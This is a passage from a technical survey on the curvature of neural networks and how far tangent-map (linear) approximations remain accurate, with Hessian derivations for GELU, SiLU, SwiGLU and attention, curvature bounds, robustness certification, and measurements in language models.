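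|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better than the plain gradient on the residual stream and the MLP outputs in all eight models tested. On attention outputs the gains were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 small the plain gradient was slightly ahead, at 0.979 against 0.962. Correlation does not detect errors of scale, so an estimate that was half the true effect everywhere would still score 1. Still, the gradient's correlation on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large was 0.006, which made it useless for ranking them, unlike RelP.

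Normalization suggests one reason why the frozen map can be more accurate than the tangent map, even though its derivative is wrong. Suppose patching replaces a vector $x$ with a vector $x'$ of the same length at an angle $\theta$ to it. The factor $r$ is then the same before and after, so the frozen map gives the new normalized vector exactly. The tangent map gives the new normalized vector plus $(1 - \cos\theta)$ times the old one. If the vectors are perpendicular, that error is as long as the correct answer. The Jacobian correctly describes how $r$ starts to change as the vector moves from $x$ toward $x'$, but $r$ is back to its original value at $x'$. Activations at the same place in a model on two similar prompts probably have similar lengths, so patching often resembles this case.

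## Curvature in a smooth network

The tangent map of a smooth network becomes inaccurate away from the point where it is computed because the Jacobian changes with the input. Second derivatives measure how fast the Jacobian changes.

### The Hessian

Take one output of the network, such as the score of a single token, and call it $f$. Its Hessian at $x$ is the symmetric matrix $H(x)$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. (A network with several outputs has one Hessian for each.) If the input moves by $d$,

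$$f(x+d) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H(x)\, d + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ is the row of the Jacobian for $f$. The terms left out of the second-order expansion shrink like the cube of the step. $d^\top H d$ is the second derivative of $f$ along the direction $d$, and half of it is the leading term of the tangent map's error.

For the two-neuron network with SiLU, the Hessian at $(2, 0.5)$ is

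$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -0.14 & 1.68 \\ 1.68 & -1.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Patching the second input from 0.5 to 0.8 means $d = (0, 0.3)$, and half the quadratic form is −0.088. Adding this to the tangent map's prediction of 2.05 gives 1.96. The true change is 1.94.

The off-diagonal entries measure interactions between inputs. Here, raising $x_2$ makes $f$ more sensitive to $x_1$. An experimenter who changes one input at a time can miss these interactions. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ is linear along both axes but curves along the diagonal between them.

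The spectral norm of $H$, its largest absolute eigenvalue, is the largest magnitude of curvature over all unit directions. A patch moves an activation in only one direction, along which the curvature may be far smaller or zero.

Machine learning papers often use the word "Hessian" for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025), for instance, bounds that matrix for self-attention. This matrix does not describe how an output responds when an activation changes.

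### One neuron has a fixed amount of bend

Differentiating the slopes from the previous section once more gives

$$\mathrm{GELU}''(z) = (2 - z^2)\,p(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}''(z) = \sigma'(z)\,\big(2 + z\,(1 - 2\sigma(z))\big),$$

where $p$ is again the standard normal density. Both peak at zero, GELU at 0.798 and SiLU at 0.5. GELU's second derivative changes sign at $z = \pm 1.41$, reaches its minimum of −0.108 at $\pm 2$, and is smaller than 0.01 in size beyond about $\pm 3.5$. SiLU's changes sign at $\pm 2.40$ and does not become that small until about $\pm 6$. A neuron far from zero on either side is nearly linear, because it is either off or passing its pre-activation straight through.

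The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it is undefined. The Hessian of a ReLU network is therefore zero at almost every point, even close to a sharp bend. Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Smooth Function Approximation by Deep Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call Swish and similar activations "locally quadratic" and point out that such units can approximate $x^2$ more efficiently than piecewise-linear ones. In their theorem on approximating smooth functions, though, both kinds of network need the same order of size.

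ReLU, GELU and SiLU have something in common that their second derivatives hide. Far to the left the slope of each is 0, and far to the right it is 1. So

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi''(z)\,dz = \varphi'(\infty) - \varphi'(-\infty) = 1$$

for GELU and SiLU, and ReLU makes the same change of slope in a single jump. Smoothing spreads the bend out without reducing it. Strictly, only the net bend is fixed. GELU's slope dips below 0 and overshoots 1 on the way, so its second derivative contributes 1.26 where it is positive and −0.26 where it is negative. For SiLU the figures are 1.20 and −0.20.

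For a long step, the total matters more than how sharply it is concentrated. The exact error of a neuron's tangent is

$$\varphi(z+d) - \varphi(z) - \varphi'(z)\,d = \int_0^d (d - t)\,\varphi''(z+t)\,dt ,$$

so each bit of bend counts in proportion to the distance still to go when the neuron reaches it. In the earlier ReLU example, where patching took the second neuron from 1 to −2, the kink came with two units still to go and the tangent was off by exactly 2. On the same step the error is 1.81 with SiLU and 2.36 with GELU. Smoothness is no help to a tangent map that has to cross the whole bend.

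We can also make the bend sharper. The function $\varphi_\beta(z) = \mathrm{GELU}(\beta z)/\beta$ approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative is $\beta\,\mathrm{GELU}''(\beta z)$, which has a peak $\beta$ times as high and $1/\beta$ times as wide as that of $\mathrm{GELU}''(z)$.

| $\beta$ | Largest gap from ReLU | Peak curvature | Mean curvature for standard normal $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
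| 1 | 0.170 | 0.798 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 7.98 | 0.401 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 79.8 | 0.399 |

The worst-case curvature can therefore be very large in a network that is almost piecewise linear. The curvature is concentrated in thin sheets where the region boundaries of the ReLU network would be, and a typical point between the sheets has almost none. The mean curvature barely changes as the peaks get taller, because fewer inputs fall within them.

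A GELU neuron with input weights $\beta w$, bias $\beta b$ and output weight $a/\beta$ computes the same function as a $\varphi_\beta$ neuron with input weights $w$, bias $b$ and output weight $a$. Ordinary GELU networks can therefore have sharp bends wherever training has made the input weights large, and knowing an activation function's peak curvature is of little use without knowing the scale of the weights around it.

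A single measure of a network's nonlinearity has to account for how curvature concentrates in a narrower region as $\beta$ grows. Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, counts the kinks of random ReLU networks with one input. For smooth activations, Holmes suggests, as one possibility, integrating the square of the largest Hessian eigenvalue instead. For a single $\varphi_\beta$ neuron, that integral grows in proportion to $\beta$, even though the ReLU neuron it approaches has just one kink. The integral of the eigenvalue's absolute value is 1.52 for every $\beta$, so it is a better substitute for a count.

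### Curvature of an MLP layer

Let $w_j$ be the input weights of neuron $j$ in a GELU MLP and $a_j$ the weight with which it contributes to the output $f$. The gradient of $f$ is $\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{GELU}'(z_j)\,w_j$. Only the slopes in it depend on the input, so differentiating again gives

$$H(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{GELU}''(z_j)\; w_j w_j^\top, \qquad d^\top H d = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{GELU}''(z_j)\,(w_j\cdot d)^2 .$$

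*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the same expression for smooth activations in general. A neuron adds much curvature only if its pre-activation is near zero, moving along $d$ changes that pre-activation, and the output depends on the neuron. In the two-neuron example with $d = (0,1)$, the first neuron contributes 0.47 and the second −2.42. The contributions have different signs, so in a wide layer they partly cancel.

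For a SwiGLU unit, write $g = w\cdot x$ for the gate's pre-activation and $\ell = v\cdot x$ for the linear branch. Differentiating the two terms of its Jacobian once more gives the Hessian

$$\mathrm{SiLU}''(g)\,\ell\; w w^\top + \mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,\big(w v^\top + v w^\top\big).$$

The Hessian of the layer is the sum of these over units, weighted by the output matrix. The first term resembles the GELU case, except that it grows with $\ell$ and so is unbounded unless $x$ is bounded. The second is a cross term between the gate and the linear branch, and it depends on SiLU's slope, which is nonzero where SiLU's second derivative is zero.

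The small unit $y = \mathrm{SiLU}(x_1)\,x_2$ illustrates the cross term. At $x_1 = 2.4$, the second derivative of SiLU is practically zero. If both inputs rise by 0.2 from $(2.4, 2)$, the tangent map predicts a change of 0.880, but the true change is 0.924. The error is 0.044, the same amount that the cross term alone predicts. Raising only $x_2$ produces no error.

In an ungated MLP, a GELU neuron is nearly linear when it is firmly on or firmly off, so its curvature is concentrated in a band of preactivations around zero. A SwiGLU unit is nearly linear only when its gate is firmly closed. Once the gate is well open, the gate's slope stays close to 1 and the unit's Hessian stays close to $wv^\top + vw^\top$, however much further it opens. The fixed-bend argument also fails here, because along a line on which $g$ and $\ell$ both increase, the unit's output grows quadratically and its slope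 never levels off.

That limiting Hessian is the exact Hessian of a bilinear unit. For a whole bilinear layer with outputs $x^\top B_k x$, the Hessian is $B_k + B_k^\top$ at every point, and

$$f_k(x+d) = f_k(x) + x^\top(B_k + B_k^\top)\,d + d^\top B_k\, d$$

with nothing left out. One gradient and one Hessian describe the layer's response to a change of any size. The exactness does not survive stacking, since two bilinear layers in sequence compute a polynomial of degree four.

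### Curvature seen from an early activation

Activation patching often changes something early in a model and reads the effect at the end. The curvature that matters is then that of everything in between. Let $h(x) = f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the earlier part of the network and $f$ the later part. The chain rule for second derivatives is

$$H_h = J_g^\top\, H_f\, J_g + \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial g_k}\, H_{g_k} .$$

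The first term is the curvature of the later part, transformed by the Jacobian of the earlier part. The second is the curvature of the earlier part, weighted by how strongly the final output depends on that part's output. The earlier Jacobian appears twice in the first term, so if the early layers double the size of a change, they quadruple the later layers' contribution to the curvature.

Applying the rule repeatedly to a fully connected network gives a sum over all its neurons. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived it in matrix form, and along a direction $d$ it reads

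$$d^\top H d = \sum_{\text{layers } l}\ \sum_{\text{neurons } j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j^{(l)}}\;\varphi''\big(z_j^{(l)}\big)\,\left(\nabla z_j^{(l)}\cdot d\right)^2 ,$$

where $z_j^{(l)}$ is a neuron's pre-activation and $a_j^{(l)}$ its output. This is the one-layer formula with the weights replaced by derivatives through the rest of the network. If an experimenter patches the pre-activation of one neuron, that neuron's own second derivative is a single term in the sum. Every later neuron that the patch moves adds another. If the experimenter patches the neuron's output instead, its own second derivative drops out completely.

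In a transformer, the residual stream carries a change forward to all later layers, so many of these terms can be large at once. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron alone, and that the two were almost uncorrelated.

Attention adds curvature of its own. Consider a head that attends to two tokens with value vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. If $s$ is the difference between their attention scores, the head's output is $v_2 + \sigma(s)(v_1 - v_2)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change along $d$, the second derivative is

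$$\big(\sigma''(s)\,\dot s^{\,2} + \sigma'(s)\,\ddot s\,\big)(v_1 - v_2) + 2\,\sigma'(s)\,\dot s\,(\dot v_1 - \dot v_2).$$

The first piece comes from the softmax. Its factor $\sigma''$ is at most 0.096, but this is multiplied by the square of the change in score, and a patch can change a score by several units. The piece with $\ddot s$ arises because a score is the product of a query and a key, and both can change. The last piece comes from changing the attention weights and the values together. All three are close to zero when nearly all the attention is on one token.

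*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far an attention head's output can move when its input tokens vary within given sets. The product of query and key, not the softmax, makes this worst case hard to compute. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids if the query is fixed, but the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens in boxes if the query varies. This result concerns only the difficulty of the calculation, so the softmax may still contribute more curvature than the product does on a given prompt.

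Normalization departs further from its linear approximation as the change grows relative to the vector being changed. Suppose a patch adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and $t$ times as long. Normalization then shrinks the old component by the factor $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, while the tangent map predicts no shrinkage. The shrinkage is half a percent for $t = 0.1$ and 29% for $t = 1$. Zhang and Wang count layer normalization "in its operating regime" among the linear parts of the network. This is reasonable when the patch is the small contribution of one neuron or head, but much less so when it replaces the entire stream.

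The choice of output also affects the curvature. The difference between two tokens' scores is linear in the final normalized vector, but a token's log-probability also involves the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the whole vocabulary. If a patch changes the token scores at rates $u$, the second derivative of that logarithm includes the variance of $u$ under the model's predicted probabilities. This variance is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token, and can be large when several tokens are plausible and the patch favors some of them over others.

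### Bounding and reducing curvature

The chain rule also yields upper bounds. Let $L$ be the largest slope of a function (the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian) and $C$ the fastest rate at which its Jacobian can change. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that

$$C_{f\circ g} \;\le\; L_f\, C_g + C_f\, L_g^2 ,$$

with one term for each term of the chain rule, and apply this layer by layer. Each layer needs only its own two constants, which come from norms of its weight matrices and from limits on $\varphi'$ and $\varphi''$.

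The bound can grow quickly with depth. Suppose a network has twelve layers, each with $C = 1$. If each layer also has $L = 1$, the bound is 12. If each has $L = 1.5$ and we multiply the slopes together, the bound is about 22,000. The network's actual curvature may be far lower, because the bound assumes that each layer stretches its input as much as possible, in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

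Singla and Feizi encountered this problem in small sigmoid networks that classify handwritten digits. They used their curvature bound to prove, image by image, that no change below a set size could alter the classification (the next section explains how). For a normally trained two-layer network, the proof succeeded on 54% of the images they tested, but for three and four layers it succeeded on none. When they added the curvature bound to the training objective, the figures for two, three and four layers rose to 84%, 88% and 90% respectively, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The bound was therefore nearly useless for the deeper networks unless they had been trained to keep it small. Interpretability researchers usually can't train for this, because they study a model that someone else has already trained.

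Entesari and colleagues tightened the calculation and extended it to convolutional and residual networks. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their six-layer fully connected network was provably robust on 52% of test images at the smallest perturbation size, compared with 43% for an earlier method based on slopes alone. They also define an "anchored" constant, which compares one chosen point with all others instead of comparing every pair, and its values were much smaller. Sharifi and Fazlyab instead limit the bound to a given set of inputs, so they only need to bound each neuron's second derivative over the pre-activations that can occur there. Their networks are small, with at most six inputs in the control tasks. On small random tanh networks, their complete analysis took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer and 47.5 seconds with three.

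As stated, both methods assume activation functions that never decrease, which rules out GELU and SiLU. This obstacle is minor because the composition inequality does not need the assumption, and Singla and Feizi's bound needs only limits on the size of the first and second derivatives, which are 1.13 and 0.80 for GELU. SwiGLU is harder to handle because the first term of its Hessian is unbounded unless the input is bounded.

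Training can also reduce curvature without any need for a proof. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, begin from the observation that doubling a function doubles its Hessian without making it any less linear. They therefore divide by the gradient and define normalized curvature as $\lVert H\rVert / (\lVert\nabla f\rVert + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. For a chain of one-variable functions $f_L \circ \dots \circ f_1$, the chain rule gives

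$$\left|\frac{f''}{f'}\right| \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \left|\frac{f_i''}{f_i'}\right| \prod_{j<i} |f_j'| .$$

The paper's version also includes $|f_i'|$ in the product, which is a mistake because it fails for a single layer with a slope below 1. The paper's theorem for real networks has the same form, with an additional factor for the width of each layer. The strategy that follows from the formula is to keep the slopes of the linear layers near 1 and use activation functions that bend gently.

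For the activation they use the centered softplus,

$$s_0(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2} ,$$

which approaches ReLU for large $\beta$ and the straight line $x/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. Its slope runs from 0 to 1 for every positive $\beta$, so the net bend is again 1. A small $\beta$ spreads the bend over a range so wide that the data see little of it. Training learns $\beta$ in each layer and penalizes large values. The method also divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and limits how much batch normalization, a rescaling step common in image networks, can amplify its input.

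They tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using CIFAR-100. The baseline used a softplus with $\beta = 1000$, which is practically a ReLU. The gradients and Hessians in the table are of the loss with respect to the input image. The last column gives accuracy when an attacker may change the image by a distance of 0.1.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
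|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70.4 | 77.4% | 38.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

Training for low curvature reduced normalized curvature to about a quarter of the standard network's with almost no loss of accuracy, and adding a penalty on the size of the gradient reduced it to less than a tenth. Much of the curvature in an ordinary image classifier is evidently unnecessary for its task. An older, simpler method, softplus with weight decay, reduced normalized curvature at least as well as the low-curvature method. Low curvature alone also did little to protect against attacks, and the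 gradient penalty accounted for most of the gain in robustness. The clearer benefit of low curvature was a more stable gradient. With both penalties, small random noise changed the gradient about a tenth as much as in the standard network.

The gradient penalty also reduced the Hessian, although it contains no second derivatives. Srinivas and colleagues suspect the cause is the final softmax in the loss, whose contribution to the Hessian grows with the square of the gradient of the class scores. They did not study self-attention.

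Reducing the curvature of an activation function can make a network less robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained image classifiers on adversarial examples with activation functions of adjustable sharpness. Robustness was greatest when the peak second derivative was between 4 and 10, which is 5 to 20 times the peaks of GELU and SiLU, and it declined on either side of that range. They trained each setting only once, but the pattern recurred across two architectures, two datasets and three training methods. This finding need not conflict with the earlier results, because the network's curvature also depends on its weights. Yu and colleagues explain the optimum through the Hessian with respect to the weights.

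Researchers have so far computed such bounds for language models one component at a time. Ataei computed second-order bounds for every attention head of GPT-2 small, allowing each head's normalized input tokens to vary. These bounds were tighter on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty, than those from a standard method that bounds one operation after another. Ataei attributes the gap to such methods adding up a separate worst case for each operation, even though there may be no single input change that produces them all. Layerwise Hessian bounds combine separate worst cases in the same way, and a transformer has dozens of operations between an early activation and its output.

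## How far from a point the linear approximation holds

The affine map of a linear region is exact up to a definite edge, but the tangent map of a smooth network has no such edge. Its error builds up gradually away from the chosen point $x_0$, so anyone who uses the map elsewhere has to decide how much error is acceptable. The linear neighborhood of $x_0$ is the set of points around it where the tangent map $T$ errs by less than that tolerance $\varepsilon$:

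$$|f(x) - T(x)| < \varepsilon .$$

Its radius is the largest $r$ such that every point closer than $r$ to $x_0$ satisfies the inequality. The network and its tangent may happen to agree again much farther away, but this doesn't affect the radius.

### What the radius depends on

The radius within which the linear approximation holds depends on the network, the point, the error tolerance, the norm used to measure distance, the direction of the step, and the choice of output.

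How far the linear approximation holds depends on direction, even in the two-neuron SiLU network from the earlier sections. From $(2, 0.5)$, the first input can rise by 0.80 before the tangent map's error reaches a tolerance of 0.05, but the second can rise by only 0.21. A radius that covers all directions can be no larger than the distance in the worst direction.

In high dimensions, the choice of norm can change the measured distance by a large factor. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and if each may change by up to 0.03, the Euclidean length of the total change can be as large as 1.7. For a transformer's residual stream, it makes sense to divide the distance by the length of the activation, because the error from normalization depends on that ratio.

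The neighborhood in which the linear approximation holds depends on which output is approximated, because the score of one token, its log-probability and the entire final activation vector each have their own curvature.

The tolerance can be an absolute amount, as above, or a fraction of the predicted change. A fraction is often more useful, since an error of 0.05 matters little when the output changes by 5 but is as large as the change itself when the output changes by 0.05. But where the gradient is close to zero, so is the predicted change, and a fractional tolerance allows almost no error.

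### A radius guaranteed by curvature

A bound on curvature gives a radius that is certain to be safe. Take a step of length $s$ in a unit direction $u$. The tangent map's error is

$$\int_0^s (s - t)\; u^\top H(x_0 + tu)\,u \; dt ,$$

which is the earlier formula for a single neuron, applied along a line. If the curvature never exceeds $M$ in size anywhere on the ball, the integral is at most $M s^2/2$. The error therefore stays below $\varepsilon$ for every step shorter than

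$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{M}} .$$

The curvature bound $M$ must hold on the whole ball, but the ball's radius is what we are trying to find. We can avoid this circularity by guessing a radius $R$, computing a bound $M$ on that ball, and taking the smaller of $R$ and $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$. Repeating this for several values of $R$ and keeping the largest result gives the best guarantee. If the tolerance is a fraction $\eta$ of the predicted change, the same argument replaces $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$ with $2\eta\,|\nabla f\cdot u|/M$ along the direction $u$.

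Because of the square root, a bound that overstates the curvature a hundredfold shrinks the radius only tenfold. The reduction is still large for deep networks. In the twelve-layer example from the previous section, raising each layer's slope from 1 to 1.5 shrinks the guaranteed radius from 0.041 to 0.00095 for a tolerance of 0.01.

The proofs of robustness by Singla and Feizi use the same inequality. Let $m$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. After a step of length $s$, this lead is at least

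$$m - \lVert\nabla m\rVert\, s - \tfrac12 M s^2 ,$$

and the classification cannot change as long as this expression is positive for every rival. With a lead of 1, a gradient of length 2 and $M = 4$, no change shorter than 0.37 can overturn the answer. With $M = 400$ the figure is 0.066. This is the argument in its simplest form, and it explains why loose curvature bounds made the proofs fail for the deeper networks.

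### One GELU neuron in numbers

The table lists the distances the formula gives for a single GELU neuron with a tolerance of 0.01, alongside the true distances at which the tangent's error reaches 0.01.

| Starting pre-activation | Guaranteed radius | True distance, moving down | True distance, moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.17 |

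The curvature peaks at 0.798 at $z = 0$, so $r = \sqrt{0.02/0.798} = 0.158$, which is almost exactly the true radius. At $z = 3$ the curvature is only 0.031, but it rises as the pre-activation moves back toward zero. On a ball of radius 0.51 it reaches about 0.076, which gives $r \approx 0.51$. Using the peak value of 0.798 everywhere would give a radius of 0.16 at $z = 3$, less than a third of the radius from the local bound.

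The middle row shows why the curvature at the point alone is not enough. GELU's second derivative is zero at $z = 1.41$, so using that value for $M$ would give an infinite radius, whereas the true distances are around half a unit.

These radii are distances in the pre-activation. For a neuron with input weights $w$, an input change $\delta$ moves the pre-activation by $w \cdot \delta$, which is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. A pre-activation radius $r$ therefore guarantees a radius of $r/\lVert w\rVert$ in input space, which is 0.08 for a neuron with pre-activation zero and $\lVert w\rVert = 2$.

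Only a step directly along $w$ reaches the error limit that quickly. The neuron's linear neighborhood in input space is a slab between two parallel planes, unlimited in every direction perpendicular to $w$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step typically changes $w \cdot x$ by only about 1/64 as much as a step of the same length along $w$. A neuron at zero with $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ has a guaranteed radius of 0.16, but a typical random step could be about 10 units long before the error reached 0.01. Random noise is therefore a weak test of linearity. Patches are not random, and they may well lie along directions that affect many neurons.

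### From one neuron to a layer

An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and some of them will be close to zero on any input. If every neuron's error had to stay within the tolerance, the neuron with the smallest radius would set the limit for the whole layer. But an experimenter usually cares about the layer's output, where each neuron's error is multiplied by an output weight and added to the others.

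Suppose the linear approximation of each of 4,096 neurons is off by 0.01, and every output weight has magnitude 1/64. If the weights have random signs, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.01. If all the weights are positive, the total is 0.64. To reduce it to 0.01, the change in each pre-activation would have to be about eight times smaller.

Neurons' linearization errors do not necessarily cancel in a layer's output. GELU curves upward near zero, so the tangent underestimates a neuron's output there whether its pre-activation rises or falls. The errors of such neurons therefore all have the same sign before the output weights are applied. Whether they cancel depends on the output weights of the neurons that the step moves, and there is no reason to expect training to make those weights random. A layer's radius can therefore be larger or smaller than that of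 its worst neuron.

### The distance to the nearest region boundary

Before smooth activations became the main concern, researchers worked out the corresponding distance for ReLU networks. No tolerance is involved there, since the map is exact up to the nearest boundary. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, used the fact that every pre-activation is affine within a region. The distance to the plane where neuron $j$ would switch is therefore $|z_j|/\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert$, and the smallest of these values is the distance to the region's edge:

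$$\text{margin}(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert} .$$

For the two-neuron ReLU network at $(2, 0.5)$ the two distances are 1.06 and 0.45, so the margin is 0.45.

Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits and found a median margin of 0.0006 over the 10,000 test images. No two of those images shared a linear region. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also found that the regions of normally trained networks were too small to give meaningful guarantees. Both papers then trained networks to have larger regions. Lee and colleagues raised the median margin to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.030 with a loss of one percentage point. In the network with the 0.030 margin, some regions contained digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

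The gain was much smaller in a larger network, an 18-layer image classifier with about 270,000 input values. Finding its margins required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues sampled nearby images and measured how much the gradient changed. Their training method reduced the median change by only about 6%.

The linear approximation can stay accurate well beyond a small linear region, because neighboring affine maps agree at their shared boundary. Past the boundary, the old map's error grows from zero in proportion to the distance crossed and to the influence on the output of the neuron whose kink forms the boundary. With any positive tolerance, the linear neighborhood therefore extends past the exact region and may cover many others. A margin of 0.0006 measures only the distance to the nearest kink, even if the slope barely changes there.

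### Searching for the largest error

A guaranteed radius is never too large, but it can be far too small. The alternative is to estimate the radius by running the network at other points and comparing its outputs with those of the tangent map. This estimate can be too large, because a search that doesn't cover every point can miss the one where the approximation is worst.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, made such a search for image classifiers. They fixed the size of the ball and looked for the largest error within it,

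$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\delta}\ \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla \ell(x)\,\big| ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\delta$ may change each color value by up to 8/255. To find the maximum they took 50 steps of gradient-based optimization.

They used the measure to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The value of $\gamma$ was around 10 when the attack used in training took only one or two gradient steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. A strong attack still reduced the accuracy of networks trained against the weaker attacks to zero. Training had made the loss so curved that the gradient at an image no longer pointed toward the changes that would fool the network. One-step attacks relied on that gradient, so they failed even though such changes existed nearby.

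Qin and colleagues then added $\gamma$ to the training objective and used a smooth activation function to make the loss differentiable. On ImageNet, their network was 47% accurate under attack, compared with 39.7% for ordinary adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalized the same kind of error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can occur when training uses one-step attacks.

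Later work has also averaged over random changes to the input. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a measure by Rocamora and colleagues that needs no gradient. It alters an image randomly in two ways, computes the loss at a point between the two altered images, and compares it with a linear interpolation between their losses. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average squared difference was about a hundred times smaller in robustly trained networks than in an ordinary one. The size of the linear neighborhood evidently depends heavily on how a network was trained. But an average over random changes gives little information about the worst direction, and all these measurements concern the loss of image classifiers.

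### Measurements in language models

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a language model layer often partly reverses what the previous layer has just written to the residual stream. When they rescaled a layer's contribution, the strength of the next layer's correction varied roughly linearly with it. They analyzed this effect with the layer Jacobian, whose error was about 5% for changes of less than 0.1 in their scaling vector. They tested changes of up to 0.5 in either direction. This result gives a distance within which the approximation has a known error, but only for one layer and one kind of change.

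In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured how much a layer's Jacobian varies from one prompt to another. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians with respect to the last token's activation. A few large singular values dominated each Jacobian. They then scored each pair of Jacobians from 0 to 1 on the similarity of their dominant output directions, weighted by singular value. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, the similarity was more consistent across layers, with scores of about 0.5 in the middle. Three other models showed the same pattern.

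Similar dominant directions are a much weaker property than equal maps. The score ignores the right singular vectors, the input directions to which each Jacobian responds. Consider the two matrices

$$A = u\,v_1^\top, \qquad B = u\,v_2^\top ,$$

where $u$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors and $v_1$ is perpendicular to $v_2$. Their score is a perfect 1. Yet a change along $v_1$ produces the output $u$ under $A$ and nothing at all under $B$. The score is also 1 for $A$ and $-A$, which predict opposite effects, and for $A$ and $10A$. A score of 0.8 therefore shows that a layer tends to respond along similar directions on different inputs. It does not show that one can reuse the Jacobian from one prompt to predict a change on another.

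The second measurement by Skifstad and colleagues bears more directly on the radius. They assumed that a layer's linearization error after a change $\delta$ is at most $\tfrac12 L \lVert\delta\rVert^2$, where $L$ plays the role of $M$. To estimate $L$, they used a controller to push the activations from a random prompt toward a reference sequence, and compared the two. At each layer they measured the error $e$ of the tangent map, calculated $2\lVert e\rVert/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and kept the largest value over the samples. With these constants, their theoretical bound on the distance from the reference held at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. The bound was looser for prompts in another language or designed to elicit harmful answers, because the linearization errors were larger.

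The largest value in a sample can miss the true maximum, so these constants may not hold for untested inputs. They can also understate the curvature near the reference point if the sampled changes are large. For a single GELU neuron at zero, a step of 4 produces an error of 2.0, and the formula gives $L = 0.25$, less than a third of the true curvature of 0.80. The quadratic bound with $L = 0.25$ would be too small for shorter steps.

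### Linear maps fitted to data

A linear approximation can also be fitted to many inputs instead of being taken at a single point. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, did this for the MLPs of six language models. For each layer tested, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted a matrix and a constant by regularized least squares, and ran the model with this map in place of the MLP. Balogh measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on other text.

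| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium exclude its first layer, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. The 513% figure for Pythia-2.8B comes from its first layer, while the figure for each of layers 7 to 15 is below 4%. Both model families use GELU in ungated MLPs, so the activation function alone cannot explain the differences.

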